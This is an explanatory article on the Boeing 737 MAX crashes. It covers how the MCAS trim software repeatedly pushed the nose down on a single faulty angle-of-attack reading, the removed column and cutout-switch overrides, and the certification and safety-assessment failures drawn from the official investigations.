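# The Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS and automation that resists human override

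## How pilots control a 737's pitch, and what MCAS did

The Boeing 737 MAX is the latest version of an airliner that US regulators first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the MAX, grounded it three days after the second crash. Werfelman (2023) reported in *Uncommanded Inputs* that Ethiopia's accident investigators eventually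 named "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause of the Flight 302 crash.

MCAS moved a single surface on the tail. Its effect on the two crews is hard to understand without knowing what that surface is for and how a pilot normally controls it.

### The tail surfaces and the cockpit controls

Pitch is the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Two kinds of surface at a 737's tail control it. The horizontal stabilizer is the small rear wing, and all of it can tilt. It pivots near its back edge while a motor-driven screw raises or lowers the front. When the front edge goes up, the airflow lifts the tail and the nose drops. The elevators are smaller surfaces along the stabilizer's rear edge, one on each side. Pilots move them with the control column, pulling it back to raise the nose and pushing it forward to lower it.

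Pilots use the column to manoeuvre from moment to moment, while the stabilizer sets the pitch that the aircraft tends to hold when nobody is touching the column. That setting has to change during a flight because the aircraft's balance changes as it speeds up, slows down or extends its flaps. If the stabilizer doesn't move, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing the column to compensate. Trimming means adjusting the stabilizer until the force on the column falls to zero, at which point the aircraft is "in trim". The mistrim is the difference between the stabilizer's current position and the position that would bring the force to zero.

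According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the KNKT, the stabilizer's front edge can move 4.2 degrees up and 12.9 degrees down, a range of about 17 degrees. A cockpit indicator shows its position in units of one degree. At 4 units the stabilizer is level with the fuselage, and at 0 it is at its limit for pushing the plane's nose down.

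Older and slower aircraft were often trimmed with the elevator. Jets need much more trim, partly because the wing's lift moves backwards at high speed and partly because large flaps pitch the nose down. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* explains that designers turned to moving the whole stabilizer because trimming with the elevator would use up travel the pilot needs for manoeuvres.

A badly set stabilizer can overpower the elevator because the stabilizer is larger, so a small movement of it has the same effect as a large movement of the elevator. If the stabilizer is several degrees too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull the column a long way back just to fly level. That leaves less elevator travel for climbing or pulling out of a dive, and if the stabilizer is far enough nose-down, there is no travel left for either.

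Holding the control column back may exhaust the pilot. Hydraulic actuators move the 737's elevators, so the force the pilot feels is artificial. A device called the elevator feel computer generates this force and increases it as airspeed rises. US certification rules limit the pull an aircraft may require to 75 pounds (34 kg) with two hands or 50 pounds with one hand for a short time, and 10 pounds for any long period. Late in the Lion Air flight, the recorder registered 103 pounds, and KNKT found that the crew could no longer hold altitude by then.

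Pilots have several ways to control the stabilizer. The quickest is a pair of electric thumb switches on each control wheel, which run the trim motor nose-up or nose-down while held and override any automatic trim command. Two cutout switches sit on the centre console, just behind the thrust levers. On the MAX, moving either one to "cutout" disconnects power from the trim motor, so neither the automatic systems nor the thumb switches can move the stabilizer. Pilots can then still move it by hand-cranking the trim wheel, a large wheel beside each pilot's knee that is connected to the stabilizer by cables. This can take very great force at high speed if the stabilizer is far out of trim. The wheel also turns whenever the motor moves the stabilizer, which shows pilots that the trim is changing. On the previous generation of the aircraft, the 737 NG, a pilot can also grab the spinning wheel to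 stop a runaway, according to the aviation blog Satcom Guru (2018).

Pulling the column does not move the stabilizer, but on earlier 737s it stopped automatic trim in the opposite direction. Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active.

Both the 737 NG and the MAX have a Speed Trim System, which moves the stabilizer automatically while a pilot is flying by hand. It trims nose-down when the aircraft slows and nose-up when it speeds up, so that the aircraft tends to return to its earlier speed. 737 pilots were therefore used to seeing the trim wheel turn on its own. MCAS was an addition to this system, and KNKT thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for ordinary speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

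### Why Boeing added it

The MAX has more powerful engines than the 737 NG. They are also larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing's tests and analysis during preliminary design showed that the new engines and their housings pushed the nose up at a high angle of attack (AOA). AOA is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with AOA up to a limit, beyond which the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls.

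At high AOA, the engines' nose-up push helps the pilot raise the nose, so each further bit of pitch takes less pull on the column than it should. This makes it easier to overshoot, and certification rules forbid it. The rule on flight out of trim, for instance, requires the pull to increase with load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the plane's weight. The column must therefore feel heavier as the pilot tightens a turn or pulls towards a stall.

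MCAS restored the missing force indirectly, by trimming the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling the nose up, so that the pilot had to pull harder to hold the same angle. FAA (2020) describes the function as a way to provide the required feel in manoeuvres that airliners do not normally fly, such as steep high-speed turns and the approach to a stall. Without MCAS or something comparable, the MAX would not have met the rules.

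"Anti-stall system" is a loose name for MCAS. Its nose-down trim does work against a rising nose, and Boeing later extended it to lower speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved in a stall, but it was not meant to take over from a pilot who was about to stall. According to KNKT, Boeing also had a commercial reason for MCAS. It wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots switching between them would need no simulator training, and a noticeably different pitch response would have made that impossible.

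### The original logic, step by step

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked like this:

1. It could act only with the flaps fully retracted and the autopilot off.
2. The aircraft has two flight control computers and an AOA vane on each side of the nose. On any one flight a single computer ran MCAS, and it used the reading from its own side alone. After power-up the left computer did the work, and the two then alternated from flight to flight.
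3. When that reading rose above a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the command depended on the AOA and on the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). It could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed and about 0.65 at high speed, where the same movement has more effect.
4. When the reading fell well below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
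5. If a pilot pressed a thumb switch, the command stopped and the stabilizer followed the pilot. Releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command, starting from wherever the stabilizer then stood.

In a real steep turn, the AOA rises, the column gets heavier, the pilot rolls level, the AOA drops and the trim returns to its earlier setting. A full MCAS command at low speed lasts a little over nine seconds (2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second). This agrees with the flight recorder data, in which the first automatic input lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one.

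With a faulty vane, step 4 never happened. The left vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high throughout the flight, so the reading stayed above the threshold whatever the crew did with the nose. Even in a dive, MCAS would have received an input calling for more nose-down trim.

According to the official accounts published later, the reset in step 5 happened only after a pilot used the thumb switches, and FAA notes that a trim input "of any duration" was enough. Without that input, MCAS moved the stabilizer once and stopped. Another early post, from November 2018, instead modelled MCAS as repeating by itself, with ten seconds of trim followed by a presumed five-second pause, and calculated that it would drive the stabilizer from 8 units to the nose-down limit in about 55 seconds (Satcom Guru, 2018).

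According to KNKT, the MCAS logic assumed that a crew using the thumb switches would trim all the way back to zero column force. On that assumption, another command of the same size is reasonable, because the pilot has established a new trimmed state, the AOA is (supposedly) still high, and the column must again be made heavier from that new starting point. The logic did not account for a pilot who trimmed part of the way and let go.

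### How partial corrections add up

Suppose an aircraft is in trim at 5.5 units when the false reading begins, each MCAS command is the full 2.5 degrees, and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees each time before releasing the switch. These figures are invented, but the example follows MCAS's original rule.

| Round | Stabilizer after MCAS | Stabilizer after the pilot's correction | Mistrim that remains |
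|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 units | 4.5 units | 1.0 degree |
| 2 | 2.0 units | 3.5 units | 2.0 degrees |
| 3 | 1.0 unit | 2.5 units | 3.0 degrees |
| 4 | 0 units (the limit) | – | – |

Although the pilot counters every MCAS command and undoes more than half of each, the stabilizer still ends up at the nose-down stop. The four commands and three five-second pauses take about 52 seconds, plus the time the pilot spends trimming.

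If each MCAS command is *m* degrees and the pilot trims back *c* degrees each time, the mistrim after *n* rounds is *n*(*m* − *c*) degrees. Trimming back fully every time keeps it at zero for as long as the pilot has the patience and attention to continue, but falling short by even half a degree adds another half degree of mistrim every round.

In real flights, the size of the command varies because it shrinks as speed increases, but each degree of stabilizer movement then has more effect. The margin can also be much smaller than in the example. KNKT calculated that with a limit of 2.5 degrees per command, two MCAS cycles without correction would be enough to reach the maximum nose-down position. Boeing's early design had allowed only 0.6 degrees per command.

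The Lion Air recording shows that the aircraft remained under control through repeated MCAS commands while the captain was flying and kept the trim above 5 units. The captain then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small to cancel the commands, and the mistrim grew until the column could no longer compensate for it.

### An override that did not last

In one sense, MCAS did not resist its pilots. The FAA states that either pilot could override it with the thumb switches, and this was true throughout both flights whenever the trim motor had power. MCAS never moved the stabilizer against a pilot's opposing switch command.

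The crews lacked an override that stayed in force. If a pilot presses a thumb switch while the 737's autopilot is flying, the autopilot disconnects and stays off until somebody engages it again. The same press during an MCAS command stopped MCAS only while the pilot held the switch and for five seconds afterward. The software then acted on the same false reading as before. It did not count how often a pilot had already reversed it, so twenty reversals had no more lasting effect than one.

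KNKT lists three ways a crew could have recovered. First, they could stop using the thumb switches, so that MCAS did not reset. But pilots learn to trim away a heavy column, so a crew that didn't know the reset rule would have been very unlikely to think of this. Second, they could hold the switches long enough each time to get fully back in trim, which would have kept the aircraft flyable but not stopped the cycle. Third, they could use the cutout switches.

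Only the cutout switches both ended the cycle and left the pilots free to trim afterwards. They cut power to the trim motor, which also disabled the thumb switches. A crew that used the cutout switches before returning the stabilizer to a reasonable position had to correct the remaining mistrim with the hand-cranked wheel.

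## The two override controls that changed on the MAX

On the 737 NG, a pilot could stop automatic nose-down trim and still trim with the thumb switches, either by pulling the column back far enough or by moving one of the two cutout switches and leaving the other alone. On the MAX, Boeing disabled the column control while MCAS was moving the stabilizer, and removed the option of using the cutout switches to stop only the automatic trim.

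Almost any pilot pulls back when the nose drops, so the first change removed a protection that required no knowledge or decision. The second removed an option that the NG's checklists did not use, and people who know the aircraft well disagree about whether removing it led to deaths.

### Pulling back on the column

Each pilot's column has a switching module that trips when the column moves well forward or back. A mechanical link joins the two columns, so both modules normally trip together. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, traced the wiring of both models on his blog, Satcom Guru, using maintenance manuals for the NG and diagrams from various websites for the MAX. He warned that he might have made mistakes, but the FAA's later description agrees with his on the main points.

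According to Lemme, automatic trim on the NG needs two signals to move the stabilizer: a command that gives the direction and an "arm" signal that engages the motor. When the command is nose-down, pulling the column back interrupts both signals. It also blocks nose-down trim from the thumb switches, but the pilot can still trim nose-up while pulling back. Pushing the column forward blocks nose-up trim in the same way. If a column switch sticks, a separate override switch lets the pilots still trim with the thumb switches.

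Column cutout is based on the inference that a pilot who is pulling back wants the nose higher, so any trim that lowers it is probably a mistake or a fault. The cutout doesn't fix the fault, and automatic trim could presumably resume once the column came forward again, but it stops the mistrim from growing while the pilot works out what is wrong.

The MAX's flight control computers have an extra output, "MCAS engage", which the NG lacks. It operates a relay in the column switching module that routes the nose-down command around the open column switch to the trim motor. The relay also switches automatic trim from 0.09 to 0.27 degrees per second, a rate that earlier 737s used only with the flaps down. Lemme notes that the slower rate allowed for a runaway lasting three seconds before anyone stopped it. In three seconds the stabilizer moves about 0.3 degrees at the slower rate and 0.8 at the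 faster one.

When a pilot pulled against a false MCAS command, the elevators responded but the stabilizer kept moving the other way. The thumb switches, the cutout switches and the trim wheel all still worked, but each required a separate action.

The FAA explained the bypass in its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that set the conditions for the MAX to fly again. MCAS acts at high AOA, which an aircraft usually reaches because a pilot is pulling the column back. If column cutout had worked as it did on earlier 737s, that pull would have blocked MCAS. The agency stressed that the bypass lasted only for the "short duration" of each MCAS command, after which the column switches worked normally again.

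Column cutout was based on the assumption that a column and a stabilizer working in opposite directions were a sign of trouble, but for MCAS this was normal operation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of aviation regulators that the FAA convened, points out that MCAS used the stabilizer to change how heavy the column felt rather than to trim the aircraft, a use the regulations had never accounted for. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a formal paper on it, and that the paper would probably have identified the danger of the stabilizer overpowering the elevator.

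The "short duration" is less reassuring because a full command at low speed took about nine seconds, and with a faulty vane the commands kept coming. The column switches worked in the pauses between commands, but all they could stop then was ordinary speed trim.

With the flaps up, automatic trim can also move the stabilizer further nose-down than the thumb switches can. The switches cannot drive it below about 3.9 units. Automatic trim can continue almost to the nose-down stop, as Lemme explained in Satcom Guru's *Trim Cutout with Severe Out-of-Trim Stabilizer can be difficult to recover* (2019). The same was true of the NG, but a pilot who pulled the control column back far enough would have stopped the automatic trim before it reached that point.

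Lemme calls pulling back "the natural reaction to a nose down runaway" and thinks that without the cutout, some pilots take longer to respond to an MCAS fault. The US certification rule on failures of automatic flight controls recognises the same reaction. Boeing's safety analysis of the trim system, which the agency made public as FAA's *stablizer trim system* (2022), reproduces the rule. The rule requires that pilots be able to counter such a failure initially without exceptional skill or strength, either by deactivating the system or by overriding it through "movement of the flight controls in the normal sense". Because the rule accepts either method, it did not require Boeing to keep the column cutout. But without the cutout, crews depended more on the other controls and on reaching for them quickly.

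The bypass also created a hazard unrelated to the AOA vanes. Satcom Guru describes a reported FAA test after the crashes that simulated a computer fault by switching on two outputs at once. One was "MCAS engage", which disabled the column cutout and selected the fast rate. The other commanded nose-down trim. Lemme thought this combination was very extreme, but he also thought the missing cutout made the pilots' response worse. According to the FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), Boeing and the agency identified an "extremely remote" flight control computer failure that required timely pilot action for the aircraft to recover.

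### The cutout switches

The earliest 737s had two trim motors, one for the pilots and one for the autopilot, and each motor had its own cutout switch. The NG has a single motor with two electrical inputs, but Boeing kept both switches, one for each input.

On the NG, moving the automatic-trim switch (marked AUTO PILOT) to cutout interrupts the arm signal and the trim commands from the flight control computers. The autopilot and the Speed Trim System can then no longer move the stabilizer, but pilots can still move it with the thumb switches and the trim wheel.

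Accounts of the other switch, for main electric trim, differ slightly. The FAA says it cuts off the pilots' own electric commands. According to Satcom Guru's tracing, it also cuts power to the motor, which would stop automatic trim as well. This difference doesn't affect the dispute over the MAX, which is about what a pilot could do with the automatic-trim switch.

The MAX has two switches in the same place, relabelled PRI (primary) and B/U (backup). Boeing wired them in series, so a 28-volt control supply passes through both before it reaches the thumb switches and the relay that powers the trim motor. Opening either switch cuts this supply, so the motor loses power and the thumb switches stop working.

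This arrangement helps a crew that doesn't know the source of a runaway, because either switch can stop it. If one switch fails to open, the other can still stop the runaway. On the NG, stopping a runaway from an unknown source could take both switches.

| What the pilot does | 737 NG, during automatic nose-down trim | MAX, during an MCAS command |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls the column well back | Trim stops; the thumb switches can still trim nose-up | Trim continues |
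| Presses a thumb switch nose-up | The stabilizer follows the pilot | The stabilizer follows the pilot, but MCAS can act again five seconds after release |
| Moves one cutout switch | With the automatic-trim switch, automatic trim stops and the thumb switches still work | With either switch, all electric trim stops and only the trim wheel is left |
| Moves both cutout switches | All electric trim stops and only the trim wheel is left | The same |

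### What pilots and regulators heard about the changes

The FAA's Flight Standardization Board decides what training pilots need when they move from one model to another. Its list of differences between the NG and the MAX included the cutout switches, but the entry read only "Stab Trim cutout switches panel nomenclature" (Baker and Gates, 2019, *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, *The Seattle Times*). A pilot reading it would have learned that the labels were different, but nothing about the wiring behind them.

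No one looked closely at how such small differences might add up. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing gave the FAA a list of the cockpit features it had changed, and the agency worried that the system changes taken together might call for more training than planned. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for assessing the combined effect and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016. The panel later recommended that the board be told of every system difference between related aircraft, whether or not engineers considered it important for safety.

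The column cutout bypass existed only for MCAS, and information about MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual during certification. The panel concluded that the board was therefore not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what training it required. Lemme thinks that an evaluation of MCAS would have revealed the bypass. An NG pilot who knew about column cutout had no reason to think it worked differently on the MAX.

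### Lemme's argument and Boeing's reply

Lemme first raised the issue of the cutout switches on his blog in early April 2019, a few weeks after the Ethiopian crash. MCAS sends its commands along the same path as the autopilot and the Speed Trim System. He argued that if the MAX had kept the NG's switches, a crew could have used the automatic-trim switch to cut off MCAS, which had no "off" switch of its own, and still trimmed with the thumb switches.

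Lemme put the claim more strongly to Baker and Gates. He said that with the old switches, Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to move the AUTO PILOT switch and fly on normally. The Ethiopian crew had used the cutout switches, then apparently failed to turn the trim wheel and restored electric power, which reactivated MCAS. Lemme said of the crew's chances with the old switches, "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine." The radio station KUOW's report *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says* makes the more modest claim that the crew would have had another chance.

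Boeing replied that its procedure for a runaway stabilizer had historically called for using both switches, so the rewiring made their function match how pilots already used them. It said it had kept two switches "for commonality of the crew interface" and that it "strongly disagrees with any speculation or suggestion that pilots should deviate" from established procedures.

Boeing was right about the procedure. The FAA states that both of the older 737 checklists involving the switches, for a runaway stabilizer and for inoperative trim, direct the pilot to move both switches. Dennis Tajer, a 737 captain and spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, told Baker and Gates that he could think of no procedure that used only one. A veteran Boeing test pilot agreed, and Lemme concedes the point. Doug Moss, an aviation consultant who has flown Boeing aircraft commercially, defended the simpler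 rule of moving both. He said that when you are pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force, "your troubleshooting techniques are very weak".

Moving both switches also makes technical sense. A trim motor can run away because of a fault in the pilots' circuit, the automatic circuit or the motor itself, and the spinning trim wheel looks much the same in each case. A crew that moved only the automatic-trim switch would lose time if the fault was elsewhere. At the thumb switches' flaps-up rate of 0.2 degrees per second, a three-second delay would add 0.6 degrees of mistrim.

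None of this explains why Boeing needed to change the wiring. The old circuit already gave the result Boeing wanted if pilots moved both switches, and it also left them the option of using only one. Lemme told the newspaper it looked to him like "change for change's sake". Boeing may have wanted redundancy, since either switch can now do the whole job, but it did not give that reason in its public statements. The "Description of system changes" section of its safety analysis is blank in the copy the FAA released.

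### What a crew would have had to know and do

The old cutout switches would almost certainly have made no difference to the Lion Air crew. The pilots apparently did not know that MCAS existed, and they never reached the runaway stabilizer checklist.

The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches, so the NG's wiring could have made a difference to them. If their MAX had had that wiring but the same checklist, they would still have moved both switches, as instructed, and lost the use of the thumb switches. The old wiring would have helped only later, when the trim wheel would not turn and they wanted electric trim back. They could then have restored the main switch and left the automatic one in cutout.

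To do that, they would have needed to know that MCAS ran through the automatic-trim switch. They could not have learned this from the switch's label, which read AUTO PILOT, because MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off. They would also have had to depart from a written procedure at low altitude, with the stick shaker (a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall) going. A captain who knew the NG's systems well might have managed it, but it would have been a lot to ask of the first officer, who, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review points out, had come straight to the MAX without flying the NG.

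Lemme's stronger claim also assumes that Boeing would have written a new instruction after the Lion Air crash, telling crews to move only the automatic-trim switch if MCAS misfired. Boeing's appeal to long-established procedure doesn't really answer this, because Boeing and the FAA were writing to pilots about runaway trim at the time and could have added a step. With such an instruction, crews would not have needed to work out the wiring in flight, but they would still have had to recognise that MCAS was the cause. Moss's objection is strongest on this last point.

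After moving the switch, the crew would still have had a badly placed stabilizer. Undoing one full MCAS command of 2.5 degrees with the thumb switches takes 12.5 seconds, longer than MCAS took to make it. But with MCAS off, the five-second limit would no longer have applied, and the pilots could have trimmed in short bursts without losing the progress they had made. Lemme also points out in Satcom Guru that the electric motor's design lets it keep moving the stabilizer under severe mistrim.

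So there is a good case for "another chance", but not for "no doubt". The old switches could have saved the aircraft if someone had told the crew how to use them, or if the crew had worked it out in time.

A crew could also get most of the same benefit from the MAX as Boeing built it by holding the thumb switches until the column force was gone and only then moving the cutout switches. MCAS would then stop with the aircraft close to trim, and the crew would have little need to turn the wheel by hand. Boeing's assumptions and validation tests treated the thumb switches as the primary means of stopping a runaway, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The panel called using the cutout switches before retrimming an "erroneous selection" and wanted the checklist to put more emphasis on trimming first. If the MAX had kept a separate switch for cutting out automatic trim, a crew who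 used it too early could still have retrimmed with the thumb switches. The FAA declined in 2020 to require the older arrangement.

Column cutout would have required much less of either crew. Lemme notes that MCAS kept triggering on both flights while the pilots were holding the column well back, which would have stopped automatic nose-down trim on the NG. A working cutout would probably have interrupted those commands even if neither pilot had heard of MCAS. But it would also have interrupted MCAS in the steep turns and near-stalls for which Boeing had installed it.

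## The safety assessment that relied on quick pilot action

Boeing ran MCAS on a single sensor. The certification rules allowed this because the company had graded a false activation as a "major" failure, the second-lowest of four grades. Boeing chose that grade because it expected pilots to notice the nose dropping, hold it up with the column and trim away the force, all without much delay.

### How a failure gets its grade

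Early in a design, engineers go through the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working, or worked when it shouldn't. This is a functional hazard assessment. The manufacturer carries it out and grades each failure by its effect, and the FAA reviews the result. KNKT judged MCAS against this scale:

| Grade | Effect of the failure | Highest likelihood allowed, per flight hour |
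|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 1 in a billion |

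Failures graded hazardous or catastrophic generally require both a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each component's failure, and a fault tree, which works back from a bad outcome to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Boeing did neither for a false MCAS activation because it had graded that failure as major, and a major failure did not require them. KNKT thinks a failure modes and effects analysis could have exposed the dependence on one AOA vane. A hazardous grade would also, in practice, have meant comparing two sensors.

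The vane was reliable enough for its grade of "major". Boeing reported 25 stick-shaker activations around takeoff, mostly from AOA faults, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is roughly the limit for a hazardous failure and a hundred times better than the limit for a major one. KNKT also made a rough estimate from the MAX fleet alone, which had flown about 500,000 hours with two vanes on each aircraft when the Lion Air vane failed. That gave one failure per million hours, which would miss the hazardous limit. A rate based on a single event is uncertain, but this one would still easily meet the limit for a major failure.

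Boeing graded a false MCAS activation as hazardous in the outer part of the flight envelope, which airliners seldom enter. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the company had met the limit of 1 in 10 million for that grade by multiplying two probabilities. It put the chance of the aircraft being in that region at 1 in 1,000, so the failure itself only had to be rarer than 1 in 10,000. The panel objected that this was not standard practice and that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance meant to help choose flight tests, not to calculate the risk of system failures.

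### Where the pilot entered the calculation

Classifying a failure as "hazardous" depends partly on a judgement about whether the crew can still be relied on. An engineer who assumes that the crew will cope has therefore largely decided the severity grade.

Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots when assessing flight controls on all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded, and could counter it with the normal controls and no special procedure. It also assumed that they would act immediately to reduce heavy forces on the control column, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions, and that they would carry out any emergency procedure they had memorised. The assumption about column forces came almost word for word from the FAA's flight test guide.

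KNKT gives the assumed response time as three seconds. The Joint Authorities panel gives it as four, counting one second to recognise the problem and three to react. In four seconds MCAS moves the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to manage easily. A full MCAS command at low speed lasts more than twice as long.

The panel looked for studies supporting these times and found none. The three-second figure is decades old (the panel cites FAA guidance from 1968) and comes from a period when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It was also an instruction to test pilots to wait that long before starting to recover. Manufacturers seem to have used it to predict how quickly an airline crew would act. But unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, an airline crew isn't expecting a fault. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many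 seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the times in the guidance, even for events they expected.

Both Lion Air crews that faced MCAS on the aircraft reacted quickly, so slow reflexes were not the main problem. According to KNKT, the captain on the accident flight pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer, but did not use the thumb switches until the ten-second command had finished. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew reacted within two or three seconds but needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to work out what was wrong. Boeing's assumptions treated pulling on the column, trimming and understanding the fault as one response, although they took very different lengths of time. The assumption about trimming mattered most, because partial corrections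 let the mistrim build up.

### What Boeing tried in the simulator

In late 2012, Boeing had pilots fly false MCAS activations in an engineering simulator with a moving cab. At the time, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing tested a movement of that size and a three-second runaway, both in level flight and in a tightening turn. The pilots could counter these failures with the elevator alone. Boeing concluded that the cutout switches were available but not required, which KNKT calls incorrect.

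The engineers produced the fault by moving the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false AOA reading. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column grow heavier, but got none of the other alerts that a faulty AOA vane sets off. Boeing told investigators that it was testing the response to an MCAS movement, whatever the cause. But the cause determines what else a pilot has to deal with at the same time.

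In March 2016, Boeing raised MCAS's maximum stabilizer movement at low speed to 2.5 degrees. Accounts differ on whether pilots ever tried this in the simulator. KNKT's factual chapter, drawing on Boeing's documents, records that they did and rated the result "minor", and the NTSB also mentions a new simulator evaluation. But KNKT's analysis states that Boeing never simulated movement beyond the 0.6-degree limit. The Joint Authorities panel found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Boeing added the low-speed values. There is no sign that any such simulator test included a false AOA reading or repeated MCAS commands.

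Boeing kept the "major" grade because it regarded high speed as the worst case. The limit at high speed had hardly changed, so the company considered the earlier results still valid. This argument is reasonable for a single command, since the stabilizer has more effect at high speed, but it is much weaker for repeated commands at low speed.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided that several would be no worse than one, because the pilot would return the aircraft to trim after each. This reasoning was circular. The most useful test of the assumption would have been a run in which the pilot did not fully retrim, but they did not do one because they had already assumed that the pilot would retrim fully.

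The analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. Boeing studied the loss of one AOA signal combined with a false reading from the other, which it considered potentially catastrophic but improbable enough to accept. It treated this case as covering lesser AOA failures and did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A single false reading was much more likely than that combination, and on the MAX it could cause MCAS to move the stabilizer.

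The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss because they directed attention to what had changed and what the change affected. The AOA vanes affected MCAS, but the AOA system was the same as on the NG and MCAS did not affect it, so the rules did not direct attention to it. The panel recommended that future reviews also cover the parts of an aircraft that can affect whatever has changed.

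### The ten-second response

A simulator test in 2012 indicated the danger. A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing's engineering records attribute this to an "inability to arrest the airplane overspeed". The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, cites an internal Boeing email of 1 November 2012 about the test.

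*That timeline on page 100 is really something*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, reproduces more of the committee's timeline. According to the timeline, Boeing first recorded the result in its MCAS requirements document in July 2015, beside a "typical" reaction time of about four seconds, and repeated it in updates until 2018. The company never gave the result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. The committee notes that no specific rule required Boeing to do so.

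This result came from one pilot in one simulator, and the phrase in Boeing's records, "slow reaction time scenario", could also describe a deliberate delay. Either way, Boeing had evidence that a fault it graded as major with a typical response could be catastrophic if the pilot took some six seconds longer. With so small a margin, the company needed good evidence that crews would react quickly, but it had only the FAA's customary figure.

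This result can be compared only roughly with the later version of MCAS. If the simulated stabilizer kept moving at the usual rate, it would have travelled 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, slightly more than the 2.5 degrees a full command could reach under the 2016 limit. But that limit applied at low speed, and the overspeed suggests that the aircraft was flying fast.

### How MCAS grew, and who knew

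Boeing had already used a form of MCAS on a military tanker based on the 767, which was partly why its engineers did not regard the function as new. The early MAX version, like the tanker's, had settings only for high speed. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed was unacceptable with ordinary speed trim alone, so it added low-speed settings in revision D of the software requirements. The FAA certified the MAX with revision E, but Boeing's safety assessment still described revision C.

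According to KNKT, Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger stabilizer movement at low speed before the certification flights and described it in an updated system document. But Boeing did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known. The Joint Authorities panel found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" in fragments. It concluded that the certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of the system's architecture, its inputs or how far it could move the stabilizer.

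The FAA was also poorly placed to put the fragments together. It had authorised a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people to approve much of the design on its behalf. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents related to MCAS, then handed it to Boeing's unit. The panel believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

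The House committee also found a commercial motive for playing MCAS down. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. In December 2015, according to the timeline in the forum post, another employee with that authority asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single AOA sensor.

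Boeing denied concealing MCAS. In a letter to the committee on 3 September 2020, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, naming it and describing it as "new". The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information but objects to how Boeing presented MCAS, and the evidence supports that objection. A regulator could know that MCAS existed and was new without knowing that it relied on one vane or that its limit at low speed had quadrupled.

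### The recommendations and the replies

In September 2019, while the accident investigations were still under way, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a correct response, but one condition was that they design the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The FAA and industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study that methods for predicting human responses to failures needed improvement.

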